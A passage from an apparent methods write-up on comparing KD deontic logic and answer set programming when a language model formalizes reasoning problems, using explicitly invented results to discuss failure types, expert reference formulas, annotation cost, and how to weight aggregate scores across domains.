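The table below shows invented results for KD and ASP with one model and 135 problems per domain. KD's figure comes before the slash. The third column counts the problems that only one logic solved. "Wrong proof" means that the solver proved a hypothesis that does not follow. In the remaining failures, the solver missed a proof it should have found. The experts wrote strict references for 40 problems in each domain.

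| Domain | Solved | Solved by one only | Did not run | Wrong proof | Solved with expert formulas (of 40) | KD's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 108 / 105 | 18 / 15 | 5 / 14 | 7 / 6 | 38 / 38 | +2.2 (−6.1 to 10.6) |
| Default | 54 / 113 | 6 / 65 | 4 / 12 | 9 / 6 | 16 / 39 | −43.7 (−53.5 to −33.9) |
| Duties | 116 / 95 | 32 / 11 | 6 / 16 | 8 / 10 | 39 / 36 | +15.6 (6.4 to 24.7) |
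| Duties with exceptions | 61 / 88 | 17 / 44 | 7 / 18 | 38 / 15 | 17 / 34 | −20.0 (−30.8 to −9.2) |
| All, equal weights | 62.8% / 74.3% | | | | | −11.5 (−16.3 to −6.7) |
| All, weights of 20, 10, 65 and 5% | 78.1% / 72.9% | | | | | +5.2 (−1.1 to 11.5) |

KD's lead over ASP is 59 points larger on duties than on defaults, with an interval from 46 to 73, so the domain clearly matters. KD suits defaults badly, since it solves only 16 of 40 problems even when an expert writes the formulas. On duties, KD leads by 7.5 points with expert formulas, about half its lead with the model's formulas, so the other half probably comes from the model's weaker ASP code. That estimate is rough because 40 problems are too few to measure a 7.5-point lead precisely.

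The failure columns separate faults that look the same in an accuracy score. On default problems, KD mostly fails because it doesn't find a proof. On duties with exceptions, it often proves something false, which could be more harmful in medicine. Translations that don't run may need a different remedy. Beiser and colleagues found that some translation errors occurred in only one formal language, while others were common to several. A better guide to ASP's notation might fix the errors specific to ASP, but probably not the shared ones.

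### Cost, and when to use one number

With 540 problems, three logics, four models and three runs, the experiment needs 19,440 translations, plus repairs. Paying experts to write the strict references may cost more than the computing. Covering every problem in every logic would take 1,620 formalizations. Limiting the references to a random 40 problems per domain reduces this to 480, or 240 hours of work at half an hour each, excluding review.

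A language model can reduce the amount of reviewing. By first checking the formulas that a model had flagged as doubtful, Brunello and colleagues could bring FOLIO to 90% correct after reviewing about a fifth of it. Without the model, they would have had to review more than three quarters. But if 10% of the references were still wrong, the errors could hide a gap of five or ten points between logics. Every reference therefore needs to be reviewed, and it is safer to save money by using fewer references.

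If money is still short, researchers should reduce the number of runs before the number of problems. In Miller's example, going from three runs to one increases the variance of a score by 80%, whereas using a third of the problems triples it.

An aggregate score is justified when the researchers know what mix of problems users will bring, or when one logic leads in every domain and the mix doesn't matter. Adding a HARMONY value would show how evenly each logic performs but not where it fails. In the invented results, ASP leads by 11.5 points if every domain counts equally. Suppose an office's records show that 65% of its questions are about duties, 20% are commonsense, 10% involve defaults and 5% involve duties with exceptions. With those weights, KD leads by 5.2 points, although the interval still includes zero. Most of the uncertainty comes from the duty problems, because they have most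 of the weight. With three times as many duty problems and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 1 to 9 points, and the office could choose KD with more confidence.
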